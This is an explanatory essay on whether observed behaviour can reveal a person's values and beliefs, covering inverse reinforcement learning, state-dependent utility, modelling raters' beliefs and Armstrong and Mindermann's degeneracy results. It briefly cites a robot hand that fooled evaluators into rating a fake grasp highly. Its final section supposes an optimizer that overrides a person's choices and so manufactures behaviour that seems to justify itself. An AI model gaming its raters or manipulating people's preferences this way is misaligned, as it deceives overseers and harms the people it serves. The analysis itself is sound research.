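In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas warned that people change how they make decisions when government policy changes, so a model fitted to their old behaviour may fail under the new policy. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) uses this warning to explain why finding a reward function that fits the observed behaviour isn't enough.

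Many economic models treat firms and households as noisily rational planners, much like the person with the coin. A firm with two actions and six possible states has twelve payoffs, one for each action in each state. But observing its behaviour gives only six independent numbers, because the probabilities of the two actions in each state add up to 1. Researchers usually supply the missing information with assumptions, such as setting some cost to zero.

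Some questions about a new situation have the same answer whichever assumption the researchers make. *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models* (Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues, 2021) shows which ones, assuming that the researchers know the discount factor and the distribution of the random influences on choice.

| Change to the situation | Do all payoffs that fit the old behaviour predict the same new behaviour? |
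|---|---|
| Add amounts set in advance to some payoffs | Yes |
| Remove an action and change nothing else | Yes |
| Add a new action | Only if its payoffs and effects are suitable combinations of existing ones |
| Change the payoffs of different actions by different percentages | No |
| Change the chances of what actions lead to, or the discount factor | Only under restrictive conditions |

Behaviour reveals the difference in long-run value between always taking one action and always taking another. A subsidy of a known amount changes that difference by a known amount, so researchers can predict its effect without knowing the payoffs. When the chances change, as in the fixed coin example, the new difference usually depends on payoffs that the old behaviour didn't reveal.

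Kalouptsidi and colleagues illustrate the problem with a simulated firm that decides each period whether to operate in a market. The firm pays an entry cost, pays a fixed cost while operating, and receives a scrap value when it leaves. They compared the true model with two others that fit the firm's behaviour perfectly, one with the scrap value set to zero and one with the fixed cost set to zero. The table shows the results for a firm outside the market when demand is at its middle level.

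| | True model | Scrap value assumed zero | Fixed cost assumed zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry cost | 9 | −0.5 | 113.5 |
| Scrap value | 10 | 0 | 120 |
| Fixed cost | 5.5 | 6 | 0 |
| Chance of entering | 87.48% | 87.48% | 87.48% |
| Chance after a subsidy of 0.9 | 90.27% | 90.27% | 90.27% |
| Chance after a 10% cut in the entry cost | 90.27% | 87.31% | 99.84% |
| Change in the firm's value from the 10% cut | +5.4 | −0.3 | +88.8 |

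In the true model, a 10% cut in the entry cost is the same policy as the subsidy, because 10% of 9 is 0.9. All three models predict the same effect for the subsidy. But when the scrap value is set to zero, the entry cost becomes a bonus of 0.5, and a 10% cut makes that bonus smaller. That model therefore predicts that the cut will discourage new firms from entering.

In one simulation, the researchers changed the probabilities of demand moving between high, middle and low, and all three models still predicted the same behaviour. Demand affects only the firm's operating profits, which the researchers assumed they could work out from data on prices and quantities. So an optimizer can sometimes change probabilities safely if this affects only how often outcomes of known value occur.

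The same problem appeared in data on American farmland. An earlier model had assumed that part of the payoff from not planting crops was zero. Kalouptsidi and colleagues dropped that assumption and used resale prices as evidence of what a field was worth to its owner. They estimated that taking land out of crops right after a year of planting cost an average of about $2,380 an acre. The two versions of the model predicted the same land-use response to a lasting change in the returns from crops, but responses in opposite directions to a rise in the cost of replanting, which is roughly what a fertilizer tax would cause.

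An optimizer has to predict how a person will respond to a change and also determine whether the change would be good for them. Kalouptsidi and colleagues found that past behaviour can be enough to predict the response but not to determine the benefit. Suppose every payoff in a person's life were doubled. Every set of payoffs that fits the person's past choices predicts the same new behaviour. But doubling is an improvement only if the payoffs have a positive total, which the choices can't show because they reveal only differences between payoffs.

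Data that don't determine a single answer may still narrow the range of possible answers. *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, by Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues, develops methods for calculating this range, which shrinks as researchers add mild assumptions about payoffs. Limiting K similarly narrows the range of values for the coin. If K is at most 5, a 51% coin is worth between 0.9 and 1.1, and the optimizer can safely take the flip.

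### Watching the person in several environments

The heads and tails readings predict the same behavior in one environment but not in every environment, because the person knows which side they want and would act on it if they could. An interpreter can resolve this underdetermination by changing the coin.

Some changes are much more informative than others. Suppose K is 1 and β is 5, as before. Offered a coin that lands heads 51% of the time or the sure 0.8, the person would take the coin 75% of the time on the heads reading and 71% of the time on the tails reading. Telling the two readings apart with a 5% risk of error either way would take about 1,400 choices. If the coin had heads on both sides, the figures would be 99.8% and 2%, and a single choice would almost settle which reading is right.

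Cao and colleagues proved a general result of this kind for rewards that depend on the current state and action. An interpreter who sees a noisily rational person act in only one environment can assign any value to being in each state and still find a reward function that fits the behaviour. But if the interpreter also sees how the same person behaves with a different discount factor, or in a sufficiently different environment, they can determine the reward function except for a constant.

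We can see why by counting. With n states and k actions, there are nk rewards. Two environments leave 2n unknowns, but both must yield the same rewards, which gives nk equations. With two or more actions, there are at least as many equations as unknowns, though some equations may repeat others if the environments are too alike. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the exact condition for two environments to be enough and extends it to three.

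An interpreter who can design the environments may not need many. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a learner that can observe a person in any environment it chooses. The number of environments it needs to learn a reward function over d states with an error of at most ε grows like log(d/ε), so doubling the number of states adds only a fixed number of environments. This is a best case, since nobody can put a person in whatever situation would be most informative. The paper also gives a method for learners with a limited choice of environments and few demonstrations.

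Observation is least useful for outcomes that never occur in any of the environments, because redistribution can give an impossible outcome any reward without changing behaviour. An optimizer may be able to bring about an outcome that was impossible in every earlier environment, such as the effects of an untested drug. The interpreter could describe the outcome and ask the person to compare it with others. Skalse and Abate showed that if two reward functions agree on every comparison between gambles over whole courses of events, they differ only by potential shaping and positive rescaling. Those differences are harmless as long as the discount factor stays the same.

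Watching what people do, even in every possible environment, can reveal less than asking them to compare outcomes. Skalse and Abate give an example in which only one action brings any reward. It can have two results, worth 1 and 0.5, but we don't know which is which. Whatever the chances of each result, a perfectly rational person will take this action as often as possible, so their behaviour never shows which result they prefer. An optimizer that only takes over the person's choices doesn't need to know this, but one that decides which result the action will have does, and if it guesses wrong, the person gets half the reward they could have had.

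## What happens when the optimizer uses its own beliefs in place of the person's?

Those results assume that the person knows how likely each action is to lead to each outcome. People are often wrong about this, which is one reason they want help. The traveller who went to a closed cafe for a drink would have been glad of an assistant that knew the closing time. The assistant would act on the traveller's desire for a drink, but would use its own knowledge in place of the traveller's belief that the cafe was open. To do that, it has to work out how much of the traveller's behaviour came from the desire and how much from the belief.

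Choices often don't reveal this. Suppose a company is about to send an employee to either a city or a village for a year, and lets the employee choose between two bonuses. The city bonus pays $10,000 if the employee goes to the city and nothing otherwise. The village bonus pays $9,000 if the employee goes to the village and nothing otherwise. The employee picks the city bonus.

On the *even-odds reading*, the employee thinks the two postings are equally likely and values each unit of money at 1 in both places. On the *cheap-village reading*, the employee thinks the city is 80% likely, but values each unit at 0.625 in the city and 2.5 in the village, four times as much, because money buys more there.

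Now the employee hands the choice to an optimizer that keeps the employee's values but has better information about the company's plans. It assigns the city a 60% probability.

| Beliefs used | City bonus, even-odds reading | Village bonus, even-odds reading | City bonus, cheap-village reading | Village bonus, cheap-village reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The employee's | 5 | 4.5 | 5 | 4.5 |
| The optimizer's | 6 | 3.6 | 3.75 | 9 |

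If the optimizer uses the employee's own beliefs, each bonus has the same value on both readings. If it uses its own beliefs instead, the city bonus is better on the even-odds reading, but the village bonus is much better on the cheap-village reading. The readings disagree about which bonus is better whenever the optimizer puts the chance of the city between about 47% and 78%.

Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, gives the general recipe. Let p(s) be the probability that a person assigns to state s, and u(x) the value of getting x. Pick any other probabilities p′(s), as long as none is zero, and let the value of x depend on the state:

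u′(s, x) = p(s)u(x) / p′(s)

Then p′(s)u′(s, x) = p(s)u(x) in every state, so every option has the same expected value under both pairs. Economists call u′ a *state-dependent utility*.

If the optimizer's own beliefs are q, it weights what happens in state s by q(s)p(s)/p′(s). Since p′ can be almost anything, a suitable p′ can make that weight as large or small as we like compared with the others. So whenever one option is better in some state and a second is better in another, the optimizer would choose the first under one reading that fits all the person's choices and the second under another. The person's choices determine which option it picks only if one option is at least as good in every state, or if the optimizer knows which state will occur. For example, an optimizer that was sure of the city would choose the city bonus on both readings.

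### Does it help to watch the person learn?

The two readings can still predict the same choice after the employee receives some news. Suppose a colleague drops a hint that is 60% likely if the employee is going to the village and 20% likely if the employee is going to the city. On the even-odds reading, the employee's belief in the city falls from 50% to 25%, so the city bonus is now worth 2.5 and the village bonus 6.75. On the cheap-village reading, that belief falls from 80% to about 57%, so the city bonus is worth about 3.57 and the village bonus about 9.64. On both readings, the employee switches to the village bonus.

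Both values on the cheap-village reading are about 1.43 times those on the even-odds reading because of how updating works. Updating on evidence e multiplies the probability of each state by the likelihood L(e | s), the chance of seeing that evidence in that state, and then divides by a total so that the probabilities add up to 1. If both readings use the same likelihoods, the expected value of an option is the same sum, Σp(s)L(e | s)u(x), divided by a different total on each reading. Dividing every option's value by the same positive number doesn't change their order, so the two readings keep predicting the same choices however many hints arrive.

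It may be safer for the optimizer to start from the employee's beliefs, whatever they are, and add its own evidence. Suppose its evidence favours the city by 3 to 2. It then ends up 60% sure of the city on the even-odds reading and about 86% sure on the cheap-village reading, and it recommends the city bonus on both. The problem in the table came from replacing the employee's beliefs with a fixed 60%, which moves towards the city on the even-odds reading and away from it on the cheap-village reading.

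But this method keeps the person's starting beliefs, which may be what needed correcting. It also requires the optimizer to know which evidence the person has already taken into account. If the employee has read the same memo and the optimizer doesn't know this, the optimizer will count the memo twice.

The readings do give the hint different chances of appearing, 40% on the even-odds reading and 28% on the cheap-village reading. If the employee's beliefs about the postings matched how often they occurred, we could tell which reading was right by watching the same situation many times and counting how often the employee switched. *Bayesian Identification*, an article in the *American Economic Review*, similarly proves that researchers can identify both beliefs and state-dependent utilities from the random variation in people's choices under two informational treatments, if one is strictly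 more informative than the other. One treatment is enough if they know how the signals work. In the posting example, though, the method requires the employee's beliefs to be accurate, and an optimizer is most useful when they are inaccurate.

### What the uniqueness theorems assume

Davidson relied on a theorem from Ramsey's decision theory that a rational person's preferences fix their probabilities. Leonard Savage proved a more famous theorem with the same conclusion in 1954. Neither theorem rules out the cheap-village reading, because both assume that the value of an outcome doesn't depend on the state. According to *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making*, Savage makes this assumption when he implicitly treats an option that has the same outcome in every state as equally valuable in every state. The economist Edi Karni, whom Baccelli quotes, calls the assumption a "convention" with no consequences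 for choice.

Ramsey's method starts by finding an event that the person considers exactly as likely as not. Some of Ramsey's followers identify such an event by checking that the person doesn't mind swapping the prizes. The posting passes this test, because the employee would be indifferent between 10 in the city and 10 in the village. But on the cheap-village reading, the employee thinks the village is less likely, and is indifferent because money is worth just enough more there to make up for it.

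Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane illustrated the problem in 1990 with two currencies. Suppose a pound will be worth one dollar if some event happens and two dollars if it doesn't. Someone is indifferent between winning a dollar if the event happens and winning a dollar if it doesn't. If we assume that dollars are equally valuable to the person either way, we infer that the person thinks the event is 50% likely. If we instead assume that pounds are equally valuable either way, we infer a probability of one third, because a dollar is worth one pound if the event happens but only half a pound if it doesn't. The person's bets are the same under both assumptions.

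Describing outcomes in more detail might avoid the problem, but it conflicts with a requirement of Savage's proof. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of someone choosing between a bathing suit and a tennis racquet before an outing. A bathing suit is worth more at the beach than at the tennis courts, so Savage's theory would treat "a bathing suit at the beach" and "a bathing suit at the tennis courts" as different outcomes. We could likewise treat 10 in the village and 10 in the city as different outcomes. The proof requires the person to have preferences about options that yield the same outcome in every state, but nothing the company offers could give the employee 10 in the village while sending them to the city.

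### Other ways to separate belief from desire

Asking the employee how likely the city is could distinguish the two readings, since an honest answer would be 50% on the even-odds reading and 80% on the cheap-village reading. Economists have often been reluctant to rely on such answers, because nothing is at stake for the person giving them, and they commonly pay people for accurate forecasts instead. Here, payment would remove the difference between the answers. A payment that depends on the posting is another bet on the posting, and both readings predict the same choices for all such bets. An employee who believed the city was 80% likely, but valued money four times as much in the village, would expect the most value from reporting 50%.

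Jacques Drèze proposed a different remedy in 1961, which was to observe people who can influence which state occurs. Suppose that on the even-odds reading the employee can talk to the boss, with no downside, and raise the chance of the city from 50% to 60%. The employee will talk to the boss whenever a bonus pays more in the city. A bonus that pays x in the city and a smaller amount y in the village is then worth 0.6x + 0.4y. For the cheap-village reading to match this, the employee would have to believe that the chance of the city was 0.6/0.625 = 0.96 and the chance of the village was 0.4/2.5 = 0.16. These add up to 1.12, so no coherent beliefs fit, and the employee's behaviour is now evidence against the cheap-village reading.

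Baccelli proves that influence of this kind is enough if it can produce as many linearly independent sets of probabilities as there are states. The proof assumes that exerting influence has no downside for the person and that the value of money in a state doesn't depend on which option they chose. Without the second assumption, we could build a separate reading for each option, and the problem would return. In practice, people also can't influence most of what they bet on. For example, a farmer chooses crops based on beliefs about rain but can't affect whether it rains.

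Baccelli argues, against Drèze and others, that beliefs can be identified from choices even without influence, for some people who don't simply maximize expected value. Suppose the employee has no influence over anything, isn't sure whether the chance of the city is 50% or 60%, and cautiously judges each bonus by whichever figure makes it look worse. This employee treats the city as 50% likely when considering a bonus that pays more in the city, and as 60% likely when considering one that pays more in the village. Those are the same two sets of probabilities as before, so the same arithmetic rules out the cheap-village reading.

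This remedy has the awkward consequence that people's bets may reveal more about their beliefs if they depart from expected utility theory, which many philosophers take as the standard of rationality. The bets of someone who conforms to it perfectly reveal nothing about their beliefs except which states they consider possible. But Baccelli warns that what we recover from someone who departs from it seems to mix beliefs with other attitudes, such as a dislike of uncertainty. An optimizer told to keep the person's desires and replace their beliefs would have to decide whether to keep or replace that dislike.

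Economists have also tried other ways to select one set of probabilities. In *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, Karni and Schmeidler accept that the probabilities are not unique when values depend on events, but give an economic reason for choosing one set. An earlier method by Karni, Schmeidler and Karl Vind relies on an auxiliary probability that the researcher chooses. *On the determination of subjective probability by choices* (2000) points out that this choice is arbitrary, so the method doesn't guarantee a unique answer. The paper develops another system by Karni and Schmeidler that does guarantee one.

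A convention may be good enough for an economist who wants to predict demand, since every candidate predicts the same demand, but the optimizer in the posting example needs the employee's actual beliefs. The draft paper *realism and representations in decision theory* argues that pairs of beliefs and desires that determine the same preferences need not be psychologically equivalent. If that is right, at most one of the two readings is true of the employee, and the problem is to find out which, if either.

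### Why did Davidson choose a theory with looser scales?

Davidson used Jeffrey's version of decision theory, in which a person's preferences don't fix their probabilities even if we describe every outcome completely. Davidson (2004) explains in *Problems of Rationality* that this version suited him because it doesn't rely on gambles. Ramsey measured beliefs using gambles, such as winning a horse if a coin lands heads, but an interpreter who doesn't yet understand someone's language can't tell which of their sentences describe gambles. With Jeffrey's theory, the interpreter needs to know only which statements the person would rather have true.

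In Jeffrey's theory, each statement has both a probability P and a desirability V. The desirability of a statement is the average desirability of the ways it could be true, weighted by how likely the person thinks each of them is. If we count a statement that is bound to be true as 0, the probability of any statement s that isn't itself worth 0 follows from two desirabilities:

P(s) = 1 / (1 − V(s)/V(not s))

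This looks like a way to calculate beliefs from desires. However, we have to know the desirabilities first, and preferences give us only their order. Ethan Bolker proved how much freedom this leaves, and Bolker (1967), in *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability*, restates the theorem for Jeffrey's theory. If P and V fit a person's preferences, so do

P′ = P(cV + d) and V′ = (aV + b)/(cV + d)

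for any constants that keep the new probabilities positive, make them add up to 1, and make V′ rise with V. When we average V′ using the new probabilities, the factor cV + d cancels from each term, and the order of all statements stays the same.

Three possible worlds are enough to show the effect, although Bolker's theorem requires many more. On the *realist reading*, a person thinks the three worlds are equally likely and values them at −1, 0 and 1. Setting a = 1, b = 0, c = 0.5 and d = 1 gives the *optimist reading*, on which the worlds are worth −2, 0 and 2/3, with probabilities of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. On this reading, the person dreads the worst world more than they long for the best one, but thinks the best is three times as likely as the worst.

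Both readings predict that the person will be indifferent between the middle world and the news that they will get either the best world or the worst. On the realist reading, that news means equal chances of desirability 1 and −1. On the optimist reading, it means a 75% chance of 2/3 and a 25% chance of −2. Both average 0. The formula for P(s) gives the best world a probability of 1/3 with the realist desirabilities and 1/2 with the optimist ones.

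Suppose an optimizer can either accept the middle world or use a device that produces the best world 60% of the time and the worst 40% of the time. On the realist reading, using the device is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so the optimizer should use it. On the optimist reading, using it is worth 0.6 × 2/3 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.4, so the optimizer should accept the middle world.

Offering the device to the person separates the readings only if we know that the person believes the stated odds. Otherwise, if a realist would use the device, the optimist reading can make the same prediction by assuming that the person thinks the device has about an 82% chance of producing the best world.

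The constant c sets the tradeoff between the optimism and the fear of the worst that the reading attributes to the person. In this example, c can be anything between −1 and 1.

| c | Probability of worst, middle, best | Value of worst, middle, best | Chance of the best world above which the optimizer should use the device |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 50%, 33%, 17% | −0.67, 0, 2 | 25% |
| 0 | 33%, 33%, 33% | −1, 0, 1 | 50% |
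| 0.5 | 17%, 33%, 50% | −2, 0, 0.67 | 75% |
| 0.9 | 3%, 33%, 63% | −10, 0, 0.53 | 95% |

If the person's desirabilities had no upper or lower limit, any c other than 0 would make some probability negative, so the beliefs would be unique. But this assumes there is no limit to how much outcomes can matter to the person. Without that assumption, preferences alone don't fix the probabilities. James Joyce's remedy, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is to add evidence about which of two statements the person thinks more likely. With suitable axioms, this fixes the probabilities and leaves only a choice of scale for the desirabilities.

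Davidson knew about the extra freedom and called it "conceptually and practically appropriate". He expected something similar in interpreting speakers, where changing what we take them to mean can make up for changing what we take them to believe. The comparison seems fair for predicting and understanding people, but it doesn't extend to an optimizer with its own beliefs. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit changes one quantity, and the result is usable by itself. Bolker's rule converts beliefs and desires together, so the new desires are equivalent to the old ones only when paired with the new beliefs.

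### Learning from people who misjudge what they see

The same problem arises when people train an AI system by rating its behaviour, because they rate what they think it did. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) cites the example of a simulated robot hand that evaluators watched on video. Some gave it good ratings for grasping a ball when it was only in front of the ball. If we know what the evaluators believed, we can attribute those ratings to grasping, which is what they wanted.

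Lang and Forré describe behaviour by its features, such as how simple a piece of code is. The evaluator assigns a value to each feature and rates the behaviour by summing these values, weighted by how much of each feature the evaluator *believes* is present. The behaviour's true worth is the same sum weighted by how much of each feature *is* present. A model of the evaluator's beliefs predicts which features the evaluator will see in each piece of behaviour.

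In one of their examples, an evaluator looks at blocks of code. Suppose we add ratings to this example, and the evaluator values a security vulnerability at −5, a syntax error at −2, simplicity at 1 and validity at 1. The table shows what the evaluator believes about each block. These beliefs are correct except for block D, which contains a vulnerability the evaluator misses.

| Block | Vulnerability | Syntax errors | Simplicity | Validity | Rating |
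|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | −4 |
| D | 0 (really 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| E | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −4 |

A learning program that is given only blocks A to D and assumes the evaluator sees everything will infer that vulnerabilities don't matter, because D has one and still gets the full 1 for validity. A program with the right model of the evaluator's beliefs will infer the other three values but learn nothing about vulnerabilities, because the evaluator never thought there was one. Even a reward function that favours vulnerabilities would fit these ratings perfectly. The second program is still an improvement, since it can detect that the ratings don't settle the value of a vulnerability. Adding block E, where the evaluator spots the flaw, settles it, because the rating of −4 implies that a vulnerability is worth −5. The program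 can then rate D lower than the evaluator did.

Lang and Forré prove when this works in general. Some changes to the values of features leave every rating the same. If all such changes also leave the true worth of every possible behaviour the same, the ratings determine what the evaluator wants. This condition holds whenever the features really present in any behaviour are a weighted combination of what the evaluator believes about the behaviours they rated. The evaluator can therefore make many mistakes, as long as the program knows which ones.

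The ratings alone don't reveal the evaluator's beliefs. Lang and Forré note that a trivial model always fits the ratings, in which the only feature is "goodness" and the evaluator believes each behaviour contains as much goodness as its rating indicates. They therefore assume that the program gets the belief model from another source. Joyce's and Drèze's remedies similarly bring in something beyond ordinary bets.

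The belief model can be broader than the correct one, as long as it can reproduce every combination of ratings and true worth that the correct model allows and the ratings still determine a single answer. A broader model may leave more ambiguity, so it may need more ratings or further assumptions. Lang and Forré show, for instance, that in a small grid world where a hand presses a button, the ambiguity disappears if the program assumes that the evaluator doesn't care which way round the scene is, but remains if it allows for evaluators who do.

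To build such a model in practice, Lang and Forré suggest using the internal representations of a large AI model as the features. A second version of that model, instructed to think about its input like a typical human evaluator, would stand in for the evaluator's beliefs. They call this the most speculative part of their proposal. An instruction may change an AI model's output without changing its internal representations, and researchers have sometimes detected from a model's internal states that a statement was true even though the model's output denied it. If the simulated evaluator still represented the vulnerability in block D, a program given only blocks A to D would again infer that vulnerabilities don't matter.

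## What if it is also unknown which of the person's choices are mistakes?

Lang and Forré's program could infer what an evaluator wanted because it started with a model of what the evaluator had failed to see. Armstrong and Mindermann asked what an interpreter could infer without such a model, even if it had the person's full policy π, which specifies exactly what the person would do in every situation. The interpreter has to split π into a planner p and a reward function R, and a split fits the person if p(R) = π.

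Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that this condition rules out no reward function. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always outputs π, which satisfies the condition when paired with any R. For the coffee drinker, this planner predicts another cup tomorrow whether we pair it with a love of coffee, a hatred of coffee or a desire unrelated to coffee. The condition rules out few planners either, because any planner that could produce the person's behaviour from some set of values satisfies it once we attribute those values to the person.

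New environments don't help here, although they separated the heads and tails readings. A situation can include the person's whole history, so the planner can match whatever they do or say in any environment.

### Four ways to explain a cup of coffee

Armstrong and Mindermann built three extreme interpretations, which they call degenerate, out of nothing but the policy.

- The *indifferent* planner ignores values, so we can give the person a reward of 0 for everything.
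- The *greedy* planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward. It fits if the person gets 1 for doing whatever they would do in that situation and 0 for doing anything else.
- The *anti-greedy* planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward. It fits if the person gets −1 for doing whatever they would do and 0 for doing anything else.

The anti-greedy interpretation is the greedy one with both parts negated, and any interpretation can be negated in the same way. The negative of a planner p is the planner −p with −p(R) = p(−R). The two minus signs cancel, so −p(−R) = p(R) = π. Someone who skilfully pursues their values therefore behaves exactly like someone who has the opposite values and works against them just as skilfully.

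Reversing the enjoyment reading gives a person who values coffee at −4, waking up alert after withdrawal at −3, and a groggy morning at 0, and who always picks the worst option. The table shows which of the three an optimizer would pick if it chose for the person.

| Interpretation | What the person values | How the person chooses | What the optimizer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | Nothing | Ignores values | Anything |
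| Greedy | Doing what they do | Takes the highest immediate reward | Drinks the coffee |
| Anti-greedy | Doing anything else | Takes the lowest immediate reward | Anything except drink the coffee |
| Reversed enjoyment | Avoiding coffee, and to a lesser extent withdrawal | Takes the worst option | Chooses the groggy morning |

The degenerate interpretations are even less useful to an optimizer that arranges the person's circumstances and leaves the choices to them. The person always does what they would do in the circumstances they face, so every set of circumstances gets the same score over a fixed number of days. The reversed interpretation does rank the circumstances, but in the opposite order to the one a coffee lover would want.

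### Can the optimizer hedge?

An optimizer that can't tell which interpretation is right might look for a policy that does tolerably well on all of them. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a result that Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017, which limits how well this can work. For any policy π the optimizer follows,

max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R)

In words, some reward function gives the optimizer's policy at least half the worst regret that any policy could have on any reward function.

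To see why, take the reward function with the largest gap between its best and worst policies. The optimizer's policy scores somewhere between the two. If it scores in the lower half of that range, it falls short of the best policy by at least half the gap. If it scores in the upper half, reversing the sign of the reward function makes the worst policy the best, and the optimizer's policy falls short of that one by at least half the gap.

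The enjoyment reading and its reversal show the tradeoff.

| What the optimizer chooses | Regret if the enjoyment reading is right | Regret if its reversal is right |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee | 0 | 4 |
| Withdrawal | 1 | 3 |
| Groggy morning | 4 | 0 |
| Coin flip between coffee and groggy morning | 2 | 2 |

Flipping the coin gives the smallest worst-case regret, which is still 2. But few people would want a helper to do that. If the reversal has a one-in-a-million chance of being right, buying coffee has an expected regret of only 0.000004. The bound is worrying only if we have no grounds for giving the reversal such a low probability, and those grounds can't come from the person's behaviour.

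### Does the simplest explanation win?

When several explanations fit the data, scientists often prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. One precise measure of simplicity is *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. A simplicity prior gives shorter programs more probability, typically halving it for each extra bit. We might hope that the absurd interpretations need long programs.

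The degenerate interpretations have programs almost as short as the shortest one that fits the person. Suppose the shortest program for any interpretation that fits is a million bits long. We can run that program to get the person's policy, then add a few lines that turn the policy into one of the degenerate interpretations. If those lines take at most 100 bits, no degenerate interpretation needs a program longer than 1,000,100 bits. A few lines will also turn any interpretation into its reversal.

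This depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the correct interpretation is the single character "0" and all others are very long. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore assume a "reasonable" language, in which the extra lines add at most a small number of bits, c (100 in the example). They point out that finding the action with the highest reward takes only a simple loop in most languages, but there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language.

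With that assumption, they prove that all three degenerate interpretations are within c bits of the shortest. The interpretation we want could still be more probable. If the shortest is a million bits long and is the one we want, the prior could favour it over a degenerate one by up to 2¹⁰⁰ to 1. But if the one we want needs 1,001,000 bits, the prior favours each degenerate interpretation over it by at least 2⁹⁰⁰ to 1.

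Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the interpretation we want is much longer than the shortest one. A reviewer of an earlier draft objected that it relied on a strong assumption of this kind without justifying it, but was convinced by their later explanation. The published paper gives three reasons for the conjecture.

One reason is that human bias is complicated. In an experiment by Dan Ariely and colleagues, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full interpretation would have to specify how strong this effect is for each person and product, including why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Another reason is that judgements about rationality vary. Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and some people changed their minds about which choice in a famous puzzle was rational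 after hearing an argument. A complete interpretation would therefore also contain information about whoever made it. Finally, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple method of separating values from mistakes without finding one.

These reasons support the conjecture less strongly than they seem to. They suggest that the interpretation we want is complex, but the person's behaviour is complex too, and the conjecture depends on whether the interpretation takes many more bits than the behaviour alone. If the shortest program for someone's behaviour worked by running their actual values through their actual biases, we could get the interpretation from it with few extra bits. Armstrong's *Preferences and biases, the information argument* argues that preferences and biases together contain more information than the policy, so the difference must come from elsewhere. That is true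 unless some short rule extracts both from the policy. Nobody has found such a rule, which is some evidence that there isn't one.

The result about reversals doesn't need the conjecture. Whatever interpretation we want, its reversal is at most c bits longer. Armstrong and Mindermann's conclusion that complexity can't distinguish the two is a little too strong, because if reversing an interpretation takes 5 extra bits, the prior makes the original 32 times as likely as the reversal. But this difference would come from a detail of the language, and the reversal could be shorter in a language whose basic search command finds the lowest number.

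Other measures of simplicity don't seem to help. Penalizing slow programs may not rule out the greedy planner, even though it has to work out what the person would do once for every action it considers. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that a planner that can read the reward function's code could recognize when this repetition is unnecessary and skip it. Limiting the complexity of the reward function alone favours the indifferent interpretation, whose rewards are all 0. Requiring the planner and reward function to be about equally complex rules out all three degenerate interpretations, but still allows a mixture that uses the indifferent one in half of all situations and the greedy one in the rest.

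### Why physics doesn't have this problem

Armstrong's comparison with invisible angels that imitate general relativity is partly about simplicity. In *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, he distinguishes two uses of Occam's razor: choosing between theories whose predictions agree so far but may differ later, and choosing between theories whose predictions will never differ. In physics, getting the second choice wrong has no practical consequences. If we start out thinking Einstein's theory is a billion times as probable as the angel theory, no observation will ever change that ratio, and engineering doesn't depend on it.

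When two interpretations of a person make identical predictions, evidence also can't change the ratio of their probabilities, but an optimizer needs that ratio. Armstrong adds that the simplest interpretation is that people are always fully rational, which we know is wrong. A reader's comment describes a friend who gets drunk and knocks over someone's dresser. An optimizer that assumed the friend was fully rational would conclude that the friend meant to do it, and might try to help by finding more dressers to knock over.

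Even if the simplicity argument also applies to physics, physicists have a reason to prefer the real laws that doesn't help the interpreter. A complete list of everything that ever happens, combined with laws that do nothing, fits the world as well as the real laws do, and a short program could generate the list from the real laws. Physicists prefer the real laws partly because they can also use them to work out what would have happened if things had been different. The interpreter already knows what the person would do in every situation and still can't separate the person's values from their mistakes.

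### When is not trying heroin the mistake?

The heroin example from the same comment also has two readings. On the *craving reading*, a person's refusals before trying heroin reflect their values, and the drug then distorts their choices. On the *discovery reading*, the later behaviour reflects what they valued all along, and their mistake was not trying it sooner. Both readings predict that the person will refuse heroin before the first dose and seek it afterwards. An optimizer acting on the craving reading would keep the drug away from them, while one acting on the discovery reading would supply it.

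Many people would accept the discovery reading if the example were opera instead of heroin. The behaviour follows the same basic pattern of indifference before exposure and enthusiasm afterwards. Heroin users often ask for help to stop, which opera-goers rarely do, but this favours the craving reading only if we assume that asking for help is better evidence of what someone values than buying another dose.

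Experiments can show that addicted people misjudge something. *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis* (2007), by the economists Kőszegi and Rabin, describes a study in which Louis Giordano and colleagues asked long-term heroin addicts how much they would pay for a future dose of a heroin substitute. Addicts who were currently satisfied offered significantly less than those who were currently deprived, even though the future situation was the same. Kőszegi and Rabin take this as evidence that even experienced addicts underestimate cravings they aren't having. The inference is reasonable, but it assumes that a future dose isn't really worth more to someone who is craving one today, and it doesn't establish whether satisfying the craving would be good for them.

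An optimizer that can administer the drug can also create behaviour that seems to justify administering it. Armstrong and Mindermann analyse an optimizer that can either leave a person alone or override their choices so that they pursue new goals. If it overrides their choices, three interpretations fit the person's behaviour. The person may have new values and be pursuing them rationally. The optimizer may have overridden their rationality in a way that happens to serve those new values exactly. Or their values may be unchanged, and the optimizer has forced them to act against those values.

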